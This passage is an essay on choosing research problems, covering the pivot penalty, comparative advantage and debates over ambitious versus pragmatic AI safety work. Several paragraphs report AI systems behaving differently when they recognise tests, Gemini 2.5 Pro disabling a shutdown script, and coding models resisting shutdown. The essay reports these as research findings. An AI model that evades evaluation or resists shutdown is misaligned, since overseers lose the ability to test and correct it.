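Ana is better than Ben at both jobs. She would do 12 units of good in AI safety or 10 in pandemic prevention, while he would do 8 or 2. If she takes the AI safety job, Ben has to take the other one, and together they do 14 units of good. If they swap, they do 18. Economists say that Ben has a *comparative advantage* in AI safety, because he gives up only a quarter of a unit of good in pandemic prevention for each unit he does in AI safety, while Ana gives up five-sixths.

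This argument depends on the shortage of posts. If AI safety could take both Ana and Ben at these rates, they would do 20 units there and neither of them should work on pandemics. Real fields can usually take another person, but each one adds less than the last. As AI safety fills up, Ana should move to pandemic prevention once the value of work in AI safety has fallen by a sixth, while Ben should stay until it has fallen by three-quarters. With logarithmic returns, the field would have to grow by a fifth before Ana should move and quadruple before Ben should. At the 21% a year by which technical AI safety has been growing, that would take about one year for Ana and seven for Ben, assuming that pandemic prevention stayed the same size.

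Both of them can also change their numbers by learning. If everyone stuck to what they currently do best, a mathematician would stay in mathematics for life, even if a few years of studying biology would make her one of the few people good at both. To judge whether those years are worth it, she needs to know how much worse people's work gets when they change fields.

### The pivot penalty

The largest study of that question is by Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The pivot penalty in research*, which *Nature* published in 2025. (Two of them, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, also studied the scooped structural biologists.) They define a pivot as a move to work that draws on different literature from a researcher's earlier work, and they measure it by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with those that the same author's papers cited over the previous three years:

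pivot size = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sets of citations

Cosine similarity is 1 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions and 0 if it cites none of them. Someone who used to cite journals X and Y equally often, and now cites Y and Z equally often, has a pivot size of 0.5. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues average the individual pivot sizes. Fairly large pivots are normal. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, reports a median of 0.60 for 2020 papers unrelated to COVID-19.

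Their main sample was 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They called a paper a hit if it was among the most-cited 5% in its field and year. They also looked at 1.7 million American patents and about a million preprints.

| Outcome | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that were hits | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Citations, compared with the average for the field and year | 30% above | 55% below |
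| Preprints that became published papers within five years | Nearly all | Two-thirds |
| Patents that were hits | 8.0% | 3.8% |

The penalty for papers is larger when preprints are taken into account. If a third of the highest-pivot work never reaches a journal, only about 1.5% of all such work becomes a hit. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, this correction lowers the rate by two-thirds, but the supplement's numbers imply a drop of one-third.

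About three-quarters of the pivot penalty remains when researchers are compared only with themselves, so weaker researchers pivoting more would not fully explain it. Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers with that person's other papers. The lowest-pivot papers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits and the highest-pivot papers 1.8 points less likely, a gap of 3.9 points, against 5.2 in the full sample. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields* reported the two figures as "2.1%" and "1.8%", which makes the effect sound trivial.

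Low-pivot papers were three to seven times as likely as high-pivot papers to pass the highest citation thresholds, from the top 10% to the top 0.1%, and the gap widened towards the very top. The data therefore don't support accepting a lower hit rate from pivoting in return for a better chance of an extraordinary result.

The penalty appears in 93% of scientific fields and has grown over five decades in 88% of them. Ten small fields, which together account for 0.18% of the papers, are exceptions. The three largest of those ten are branches of computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The databases treat each year's conference as a new journal, so a computer scientist who has stayed in the same area may appear to have moved. Larger branches of computer science show the usual penalty, but the measure works badly for machine learning, so these figures are less reliable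 for planning a move into it.

### Does moving cause the drop?

Part of the penalty could come from reputation, if scientists cite people they already know. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person in the same journal, which reach roughly the same readers, the penalty was about 28% less steep. They think missing expertise explains more of it. High-pivot papers often combine sources in unusual ways but use few of the field's standard combinations. Highly cited papers usually have many standard combinations and a few unusual ones.

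Researchers choose when to pivot, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Some move because they have found an excellent opportunity, so the average researcher would do worse by pivoting than they did. Others move because their old project has failed, and they might have written poor papers anyway. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who were building on it have a reason to work on something else, whatever their talents. For a cleaner test, Hill and colleagues compared these scientists with others who had cited different papers from the same journal and year.

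In the preprint, researchers who had cited a retracted paper more than once increased their average pivot size by 0.037 after the retraction, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. This supports a causal link, but the fall is suspiciously large. Across ordinary papers, going from a pivot of 0 to a pivot of 1 is associated with a drop of about 7 points, so an increase of 0.037 should lead to a drop of only about a quarter of a point. Either a forced pivot is much worse than a chosen one, or a retraction also damages the work of researchers who don't pivot.

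The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, asked one reviewer to assess the preprint. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, quote the reviewer, who praised its data and broad applicability but thought it paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting and to when the rewards arrive. The reviewer also asked why the study compared journals instead of fields. In the *Nature* supplement, Hill and colleagues also find the penalty when they classify the cited papers into 154 fields, which answers that question. They report similar results whether they count citations for two, five or ten years.

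Counting a paper's citations over a longer period still doesn't show whether a biologist's fifth paper on AI is better than her first, which is what she most needs to know if she plans to work on AI for twenty years. Hill and colleagues leave the question of whether to persist or give up after a failed pivot to future research. Dashun Wang, one of the study's leaders, told Physics World that changing direction appears to put researchers at a disadvantage "at least initially".

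### What happened with COVID-19

The pandemic gave scientists an unusually strong reason to change topics. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new papers were about COVID-19, and every field contributed some. The median pivot size of these COVID-19 papers was 0.82. They hadn't had time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often earlier papers in the same journals had become hits.

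COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals than other papers. But among COVID-19 papers, those with larger pivots did worse, and the difference offset most of the topic's advantage. On average, the 45% of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots appeared in worse journals than non-COVID papers with median or smaller pivots.

The pattern was less consistent across fields for COVID-19 papers. Larger pivots were associated with worse journals in 59.5% of fields, compared with 89.5% for other papers from the same year. Chance alone would produce that result in about half of fields if pivot size made no difference. Many fields had few COVID-19 papers, so their individual results are unreliable, but the study still gives only weak evidence that researchers in every discipline are penalized for moving to an urgent new problem.

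Journal rank is also a poor guide to what people needed in 2020. An engineer who worked out how to ventilate classrooms may have prevented many infections with a paper in an obscure journal. The preprint includes two measures of practical use. The highest-pivot papers were 43% less likely than the lowest-pivot ones to be cited in a later patent, and the highest-pivot patents added 29% less to their owners' stock-market value. These results suggest that the penalty reflects more than academic taste, but a patent's market value is a weak measure of its value to people who can't pay.

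### How large is the penalty beside the gap between fields?

According to the *Nature* supplement, researchers who switch to a new broad field are about 40% less likely to write a hit paper, a factor of about 1.7. Even the gap between the smallest and largest pivots, after counting unpublished preprints, is only about fivefold. If one field is a hundred times better than another for a typical researcher, both differences are far too small to reverse the choice.

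When fields differ less in expected impact, the losses from switching are more likely to outweigh the gains. AI safety's 20-fold lead over pandemic prevention shrank to about 4.5-fold after the correction for the optimiser's curse. A 40% loss would reduce that lead to 2.7-fold, which still favours the move, but a fivefold loss would more than cancel it. A virologist would probably lose somewhat less than fivefold, since her papers in her own field already involve ordinary pivots. But she might also publish fewer papers in the new field, which a comparison of hit rates doesn't measure. The data also leave out people who tried to switch and never finished anything.

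All this assumes that the chance of a hit is proportional to the good someone does, which may be far from true. A biologist's first report on AI policy could persuade a regulator but receive only three citations. She could also write a much-cited paper that protects nobody.

### What it takes to make scientists move

Scientists seem reluctant to move far from their earlier work. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied competitions in which the National Institutes of Health set aside money for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared the size of each grant with how far applicants would have to move from their earlier work to infer how much money made the change worthwhile. According to the American Economic Association, scientists were much more likely to respond when the topic was close to what they already did.

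*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary for a wider audience, estimates that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change, a common size in Myers's data. None of the NIH's usual grants pays that much. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a qualitatively small change required an extra $1 million a year, four times the normal funding.

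At $200,000 per researcher-year, $4 million would pay for 20 years of one person's work. A funder who wants more research on a neglected problem might therefore do better to train newcomers than to persuade an established laboratory to leave its specialty. This comparison slightly understates the value of funding the laboratory, which would also spend the grant on research. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

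The grants did change what people worked on. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. This is consistent with researchers switching topics for a grant and then returning to their earlier work. These scientists were responding to money, though, so their reluctance to switch may overstate the difficulty for someone who wants to move because she cares about the new problem.

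### People who moved, and one who didn't

80,000 Hours' *Why many people underrate investigating the problem they work on* describes two careers that illustrate personal fit. Lennart Heim knew a lot about computer hardware, but at first he assumed this expertise couldn't matter much for AI risk, because otherwise somebody would already be working on it. He later moved into compute governance, the effort to reduce risks from AI by regulating the computing power it depends on. Gregory Lewis thinks AI is probably the most pressing problem in the world, but he works on preventing catastrophic pandemics, partly because he trained as a doctor.

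Both decisions can be explained by comparative advantage. Heim found a part of the new field where his old skills were scarce, so he didn't have to compete with machine-learning researchers at machine learning. Lewis ranks the problems much as 80,000 Hours does but still chose the one where he expected to be more useful. Jared Kaplan's move from physics to Anthropic is more spectacular but probably less useful as an example, since few physicists have that option.

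A physicist can't learn from such stories how likely she is to succeed. If 1,000 physicists tried AI safety, an advice website could fill a page with success stories whether 50 or 500 of them did well. Nobody knows what Heim or Kaplan would have achieved if they had stayed, either. The stories are more useful for learning which skills transfer and what kinds of job exist. The same 80,000 Hours adviser mentions people who took jobs on a problem because they had heard it was important, then lost motivation because they couldn't believe in their organisation's approach.

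### Trying a field before joining it

A researcher who doesn't know how well a field would suit her can spend some time finding out. Suppose she does 1 unit of good a year in her present field. In a new field she would do 5 units a year if she were well suited to it and 0.2 if she weren't, and she puts her chance of being well suited at 10%. On average she would do 0.68 units a year there, so she shouldn't move outright.

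But a six-month trial might be worth its cost, which is the half unit of good she would otherwise have done. If the trial tells her for certain whether she is well suited, she has a 10% chance of gaining 4 units a year for the rest of her career, and otherwise she goes back. The trial is worthwhile when

chance of moving × yearly gain × years left > good given up during the trial

Real trials are sometimes wrong. Suppose 80% of people who would do well get a good result from this one, but so do 20% of people who wouldn't. If she moves whenever the result is good, her expected gain falls from 0.4 units a year to about 0.18.

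| Years left after the trial | Gain if the trial is always right | Gain if it makes mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Even the unreliable trial returns more than ten times what a researcher gives up for it if she has 30 years left, but it isn't worth doing if she has only two. A student may also give up less during the trial than an established scientist, because she is usually less productive in her current field. The pivot penalty gives her another, smaller advantage, since Hill and colleagues found some evidence that the penalty gets slightly steeper later in a career.

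A trial is useful only if its result could change her decision, so she should decide beforehand what result would make her move. The pivot penalty makes this harder. Most people, including some who would eventually be good at the new field, do worse work than usual when they first enter it, so judging a trial by output alone would rule out too many people. How quickly she improves and what experienced people in the field think of her work are probably better signs.

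The people who would gain the most from a trial often have the least job security. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked a nationally representative sample of academic researchers how hypothetical grants would change their research. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. A postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends next year may be unable to risk six months without a paper, even if the trial is well worth doing for the world's sake.

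Funders could pay for that time. Myers wrote in 2019 that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. *Nature*'s editors have since argued that researchers should have incentives to explore new fields, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. Wang suggests protected time and pairing newcomers with established scholars. Without such support, a researcher can still write one paper with somebody in the new field while she keeps her present job. In Hill and colleagues' data, papers by teams with new co-authors tended to have more impact, though this didn't remove the pivot penalty.

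## Within AI safety, should researchers attack the hardest problem or the solvable ones?

A researcher who picks AI safety for its importance still has to choose between important and tractable projects within it. Suppose a physicist has joined the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety. She could spend six months measuring how often current models lie under pressure, and would almost certainly get a paper out of it. Or she could work on how to give a goal to a machine much smarter than its makers and be sure that it keeps that goal. She has no idea how to start on the second problem, but if people must eventually solve it, a hundred papers about current models may not help.

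Researchers can't use the formula for comparing fields to choose between the hardest problem and the solvable ones within AI safety, because the formula represents the field as one problem. It also relies on the assumption that each doubling of effort solves some share of that problem, but some of the field's critics think most AI safety work solves none of it.

### Searching under the streetlight

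The *streetlight effect* is the habit of working where results come easily, even though the answer probably lies elsewhere. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) claims that most AI safety researchers work this way, choosing easy problems over ones that could decide whether humanity survives.

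He explains it partly by selection. In his example, Alice and Bob are new graduates with short grants. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check. She comes to see why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance work. Bob studies debate, in which AIs argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. He gets some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying, although nobody can measure whether the results make anyone safer. After this has happened many times, most of the people left in the field are working on easy problems.

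Wentworth admits that the same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones. So the story is a good reason not to treat a topic's popularity as evidence of value, but it doesn't show that Bob is wasting his time. One commenter doubted the example, saying that no theoretical argument rules out either approach and that Alice may have given up at the first obstacle.

Wentworth's other explanation is psychological. Carol, a third newcomer, realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors its makers use to check on it. She wonders whether the makers could manage without trusting the sensors, sees no way to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier. Later she justifies the switch, perhaps by saying that the easier version will still make useful progress. This part of the argument is weaker because it treats any reason Carol gives as a rationalisation, even a good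 one. Hamming, who wanted researchers to have an "attack" before they started on a problem, might have advised her to switch too.

### The case for the hard core

Wentworth prefers to work backwards from the goal. In one exercise, he asks researchers to imagine that their field has achieved perfection and to list the main barriers between that state and the present. He tests easier work by asking whether it will still be relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem and several other things have changed unpredictably. For example, a fix for one chatbot's bad habit would probably fail this test.

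Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a specific hard problem, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will spread rapidly to many new areas, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it won't. He compares this to human evolution, which shaped people to reproduce but didn't stop them from inventing birth control.

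In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) asked whether each of about a dozen proposals would help with this problem if it succeeded. He attributed one of them to Cotton-Barratt: train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable AI directed at any goal, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Truth is much harder to specify than diamond, so in his view the plan assumes that the difficult part is already solved. Soares imagined most of these exchanges with his colleagues, and he warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of them.

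In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares called it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because he thought alignment extraordinarily hard. He was worried because almost nobody was trying to solve it. He compared the field to pandemic planners who ignore the worst outbreaks and spend most of their effort on getting people to eat better.

This is an argument from neglectedness. Soares estimated that three to six people were doing the foundational work he had in mind. One more person would have enlarged that group by at least a sixth, while one more person today adds less than 0.2% to technical AI safety as a whole. On those figures, the physicist should join the small group unless doubling it would solve only about a hundredth as much as doubling the whole field.

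It might well solve that much less. Soares himself guessed that, at the previous decade's pace, such work would take a century to produce an adequate understanding of minds. He hoped that early breakthroughs would lead to others, or that one of fifty people would find something that six had missed. The area has also become less neglected. A grantmaker at one large funder later counted about $40 million in grants in a year to people using mathematical methods to seek stronger safety guarantees.

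### The case for solvable steps

Researchers can find out from experiments when they are wrong. A commenter on Wentworth's post thought the lack of such feedback was a central difficulty for theoretical work on alignment, which can end in elegant mathematics that has no bearing on any real system. Experiments also build up a shared body of results. If several groups test their methods on the same models, they can repeat one another's work and abandon the methods that perform worse, and a newcomer can learn in months what they know.

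Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, answered Wentworth with an example from the history of language research. For years, some language researchers insisted that neural networks learned only surface patterns, so building bigger ones wasn't progress towards real understanding. Gao thinks this view has become hard to defend. He also says that the papers on large language models that now look most important got little attention or respect when they appeared. This history supports both sides. Work that looked shallow turned out to be progress towards real understanding, but a research community also overlooked its best work in favour of what was fashionable, which is close to Wentworth's complaint.

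*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) similarly argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks, and that alignment will probably progress the same way. But developers could tolerate thousands of failed attempts to make models more capable because a failed model was merely useless. If Soares is right, the alignment failure that matters most may leave nobody able to learn from it.

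Easier work can also be useful straight away. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists cases in which researchers used a partial understanding of AI models to improve them. In 2013, for example, two researchers developed a way to see what an image classifier was responding to and used it to find a better classifier. These cases don't show that partial understanding reduces risk, since the improvements were in the models' performance.

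### What Google DeepMind's team gave up

Researchers have argued about this most concretely in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Training sets the billions of numbers in a language model, and nobody writes down what they do. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what they compute. The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and its most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer a model completely. In September 2025 Wiblin introduced an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, by reporting that Nanda now considered this aim "probably dead".

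A few months later, Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) why complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main goal. The team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and had found that most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters, such as long chains of reasoning by large models. It now picks a goal that would help advanced AI go well and then a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that should track progress towards the goal.

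The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows why. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that people can recognise what each feature means. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged them mainly by how accurately they reproduced the original activity with few features. The scores improved, but it was unclear what the improvement was useful for. The team learned more by trying to use the features. It had predicted that detectors built from them would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The features did help researchers make unexpected discoveries, such as that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a given person or place. The team concluded that the method was useful but didn't justify as much effort as the field was putting into it.

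Nanda's team takes its favourite example of pragmatic interpretability from Anthropic (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda stresses that this simple technique worked better than more complex ones. His team acknowledges that the direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would itself have caused the bad behaviour, but doesn't believe this happened.

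Sometimes the team doesn't look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would shut down partway through a set of math problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to prioritize finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Another group then found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even when given that instruction. The explanation was right for Gemini, but it would do badly on Wentworth's test.

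The team claims only that the next researcher should be more pragmatic, because they think curiosity already draws more people to basic science than its value justifies. They don't want ambitious work to stop, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it there should be.

### The defence of full understanding

In December 2025, Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defended the goal that Nanda's team had dropped. Gao compared pragmatic methods to fixing a program by changing settings until it works. The programmer doesn't know why it works, so she can't tell when it will break. Future AI will probably differ greatly from current models, so Gao wants knowledge that applies to both, and he thinks that requires understanding the mechanism.

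Gao also disputes the claim that ambitious work lacks feedback. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which had 64 channels each and over 1,500 in total. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because the group trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao acknowledges this but guesses that the methods will extend to existing models. His next goal is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a 2018 model.

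One commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible, since an AI contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. If Gao only wants more reliable answers than simpler methods give, the commenter couldn't see what made the project ambitious. Another commenter made what may be the best argument for the project, which is that training a model against a detector also teaches the model to hide whatever the detector is meant to catch. Someone who understood why the model misbehaved could correct the cause, and might be harder to fool.

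Evidence from 2026 is discouraging for both sides. In January, researchers published AlgZoo, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had interpreted. If models that small can go unexplained, complete explanations of the largest ones are a very long way off. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, reports that many-purpose features remain hard to read and that some sparse autoencoder features correspond to nothing people can interpret or use. It considers two responses, rethinking the basic units of a model's computation (roughly the ambitious answer) or questioning and editing models in ordinary language (roughly the pragmatic one). It also warns that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of what happens inside it. That is a problem for a team that often starts by reading this reasoning, although in the shutdown case the researchers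 tested their interpretation by changing the prompt.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the DeepMind approach, argues that a team can't pursue understanding and good test scores at the same time, because the scores soon determine which projects survive. Its example is a newer tool that describes a model's internal activity in sentences. Users can't trace which part of the activity produced a description, and the tool may describe thoughts the model never had.

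### Does partial progress add up?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on the DeepMind post, complained that whole areas of AI safety no longer even aspire to solve alignment. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at DeepMind, replied that most progress in the world comes from small steps, and that some people do believe such steps can greatly reduce the risk.

They disagree about where the risk comes from. Suppose AI poses a 10% risk of catastrophe. If ten kinds of failure contribute 1 percentage point each, a researcher who fixes an easy one has removed a tenth of the danger. If the sharp left turn contributes 9.9 points and nine easier failures share the remaining 0.1, fixing all nine removes only 1% of the danger. Someone with the first view will think Bob is doing well, and someone with the second will think he is working on what is easy instead of what matters, even though they agree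 about what he has found.

Soares applied the second view to interpretability. Interpretability would solve his problem only if the tools still worked on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, if the resulting AI's design made it easy to aim at a chosen goal, and if the tools gave people a deep enough understanding to aim it. He doubted all three conditions but still wanted more interpretability research, because better tools would help whoever found another solution.

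The answer also depends on whether today's systems resemble later ones. Nanda's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to look broadly like current language models, at least if they arrive soon. The team points out that anyone who expects something very different should be less enthusiastic about nearly all experimental safety work, and that much ambitious interpretability doesn't transfer between models either. Gao's case is strongest if the design of AI changes. But Soares would worry even if the design stayed the same, because in his scenario a familiar kind of system starts to behave differently.

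### Important questions that someone can start on

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, looked for questions that are both important and actionable. He thought very little alignment research was both relevant to the hardest parts of the problem and easy for a new researcher to join without first absorbing someone else's unusual worldview. One of his questions was how to find more research like this. Others were how difficult alignment is likely to be, which experiments would change people's minds about that, and what result would deserve a $1 billion prize.

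Funders would redirect a lot of money if they knew how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, they should push for international coordination, but otherwise they might do better to help careful developers stay ahead. Karnofsky estimated that fewer than 20 people at organisations worked full-time on questions like these. The questions are vague and intimidating, but a researcher can at least begin one by reading the existing arguments and writing down which seems stronger.

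He suggested that people test whether they can do this work before committing much time to it. They should first picture a day spent on the question, then read enough to begin, then set aside a real day and see whether they manage two hours of focused work. Those who do can try to spend about 60 hours on it over four weeks, and after that several months. He expected most people to stop before the four-week stage.

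A researcher finishing a doctorate in AI governance gave newcomers similar advice, modelled on startups. He thought 80% to 100% of their early project ideas would be bad, so they should write down at least ten, ask someone senior to rank them, test small versions and change course quickly. He once dropped his other work for a day to catalogue Twitter reactions to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. His colleagues were excited by the results, so he expanded them into a case study for his doctorate.

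Some readers objected that newcomers who follow this advice will adopt their seniors' blind spots. One believed that physicists could have laid the foundations of quantum computing much sooner if supervisors hadn't spent decades telling students to calculate instead of asking what quantum mechanics meant. Another answered that more than 95% of new doctoral students in AI at Berkeley have bad ideas, mostly because they don't yet know the field.

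Short tests also favour easy problems, which is how Wentworth's field lost Alice. Suppose a researcher thinks she has a 20% chance of eventually solving a problem. If she will solve it, her chance of seeing a promising sign in the first month is 90% for an easy problem and 10% for a hard one. If she won't, she never sees a sign. After a month without one, her estimate should fall to about 2% for the easy problem but only to 18% for the hard one. The DeepMind team, which aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, partly allows for this. It would let a researcher keep the hard problem and try a new approach every two weeks, and it accepts that some work needs longer.

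### How much time each view assumes

Nanda's team bases its advice partly on the possibility that advanced AI will arrive fairly soon. Small test projects suit that view when their results are immediately useful, but using them to train newcomers assumes there will be years left to apply what they learn. One defender of ambitious interpretability considered a direction promising if it could produce results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Wentworth thought interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the world had "about 10x more time" than it seemed to have.

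Suppose an ambitious project has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good but needs ten years, and a pragmatic one will reliably do 3 units within two years. If the ambitious result is worthless once dangerous AI exists, its expected value is 10 units times the chance that more than ten years remain. It beats the pragmatic project when that chance is above about 30%. Ord puts the chance at over half, so someone who shares his forecast should choose the ambitious project, while someone who puts it at 20% should choose the pragmatic one.

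### Signs that a hard problem is yielding

The 10% in that example is the hardest number for a researcher to check. Interpretability has some useful tests. Gao's group removes everything outside a proposed circuit and sees whether the circuit alone still performs the task. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers have devised, so the first score above zero would be evidence of progress. A complete account of a model from AlgZoo would be too, particularly if researchers could use it to correctly predict the model's mistakes before observing them.

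Theoretical work on how to aim a mind has nothing comparable. Commenters on Wentworth's post pointed out that Einstein took about ten years to go from his first inkling of relativity to a theory, and that funders have no good way to tell someone in that position from someone who is just stuck. Soares also doesn't expect AI systems to settle the matter by misbehaving in revealing ways. When colleagues said they would change their minds if models were strangely bad at answering ethical questions, he objected that his theory doesn't predict that, and that people may get little more warning than they already have.

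## Does science do better when researchers choose different problems?

When nobody can tell which approach will work, a field has good reason to try several. But if every researcher looks at the same evidence and picks the approach that seems most likely to succeed, nobody tries the others.

### One molecule and two methods

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess at the structure and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with crystallography, so all of them use it. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

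Kitcher assumed that at most one of the two methods can succeed. One of his formulas also makes the first people to try a method more useful than later ones:

chance of success with n people = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited help, and k is how quickly its chance of success rises as more people work on it. In an example with 30 chemists, p is 50% for crystallography and 30% for models, and k is 0.1 for both.

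| How the chemists choose | Crystallography | Models | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the more promising method | 30 | 0 | 48% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 22 | 8 | 61% |
| A planner divides them | 18 | 12 | 63% |

The 30th crystallographer adds only 0.3 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first model builder would add 2.9. The community would therefore do better if some chemists switched to model building, even though it is the less promising method and no chemist has misjudged the evidence.

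A community can also be too small to benefit from splitting up. If there were only five chemists, the fifth would add 3.2 points to crystallography, more than the first model builder would add. With these numbers, the seventh chemist is the first who should build models.

Kitcher made a similar argument about rival theories. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thought geology benefited from their work, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable given the evidence at the time.

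In his simplest model of theory choice, exactly one of two theories is true, and working only on the false one does as much harm as working only on the true one does good. If a divided community that settles the question gains half as much as one that backed the true theory from the start, it should divide when

chance that a true theory overcomes its problems > 2 × (q₁ − q₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each theory is true. At 55% and 45%, the community should divide if a true theory has more than a 20% chance of overcoming its problems. At 90% and 10%, it should never divide. The model considers only a serious effort on both sides, though, and supporting one du Toit costs very little.

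### How a race for credit spreads people out

Nobody directs scientists in this way, but Kitcher argued that ambition can do much of the planner's work. Imagine that the chemists care only about a prize for finding the structure, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Each chemist then compares the methods by

chance that the method succeeds ÷ number of people using it

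Crystallography becomes less attractive as more researchers work on it, and people leave it until nobody can improve their chances by switching. In the example, this happens with 22 crystallographers and 8 model builders, which gives the community a 61% chance of success, nearly as high as under the planner's division.

Michael Strevens gave a similar explanation of the *priority rule*, the convention that credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) treats the rule as a way of distributing effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. A second discovery of the same thing usually adds little, though it seems harsh to give nothing to a scientist who finishes a week late. Because the rule rewards scientists only for coming first, they have a reason to ask whether others will make the discovery without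 them.

This defence assumes that the first result is correct. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's work, which is how they find out whether a result holds up. If many published findings are wrong, the second team to reach a result may add a great deal, but the rule gives it almost no credit.

Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised both models for a different reason. Kitcher and Strevens assumed that scientists know how many people are pursuing each approach and how likely each approach is to succeed. According to Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, small changes to these two assumptions undo the conclusions. Kitcher had anticipated this objection, arguing that scientists often sense when a method has too many or too few people, and that exact probabilities idealise this sense.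 His reply is plausible for a small specialty whose members meet every year, but less convincing for someone comparing whole fields, since even the number of people in AI safety is uncertain.

Ambition also fails when a method needs several people before it works at all. In another of Kitcher's formulas, returns follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose each method needs ten people to reach its full chance of success. With all 30 chemists on crystallography, each has a 1.7% chance of the prize. Anyone who left alone to build models would have a 0.8% chance, so nobody leaves. But if three left together, each would have a 2.2% chance. Others would then follow until 11 people were building models, and the community's chance of success would rise from 50% to 80%. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director with enough authority to bring a whole group over to the new method.

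### Why Carol stays out

In Kitcher's model, the chemists are equally able and all work on the molecule. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists who differ in ability and can continue their ordinary research instead.

In their model, each scientist has an amount of scientific capital, h, which combines ability with money, equipment and contacts. H is the total for everyone in the race. A problem of difficulty d takes d ÷ H units of time to solve on average, and each scientist's chance of solving it first is h ÷ H. The winner gets V and the others get nothing. Everyone who enters pays a fixed cost F, for example to learn a technique, and gives up other work worth x per unit of capital per unit of time. Therefore

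expected payoff = V × h/H − x × h × d/H − F

Alice, Bob and Carol study ancient languages, and someone has just found a sequence of Stone Age symbols in a cave. Alice is a renowned scholar with a capital of 10, Bob has 5, and Carol, who is early in her career, has 4. With V = 20, d = 5, x = 1 and F = 4, each person who enters gets a payoff of 15 × h/H − 4, and anyone who stays out gets 0.

| Who enters | Alice | Bob | Carol | Expected time to solve |
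|---|---|---|---|---|
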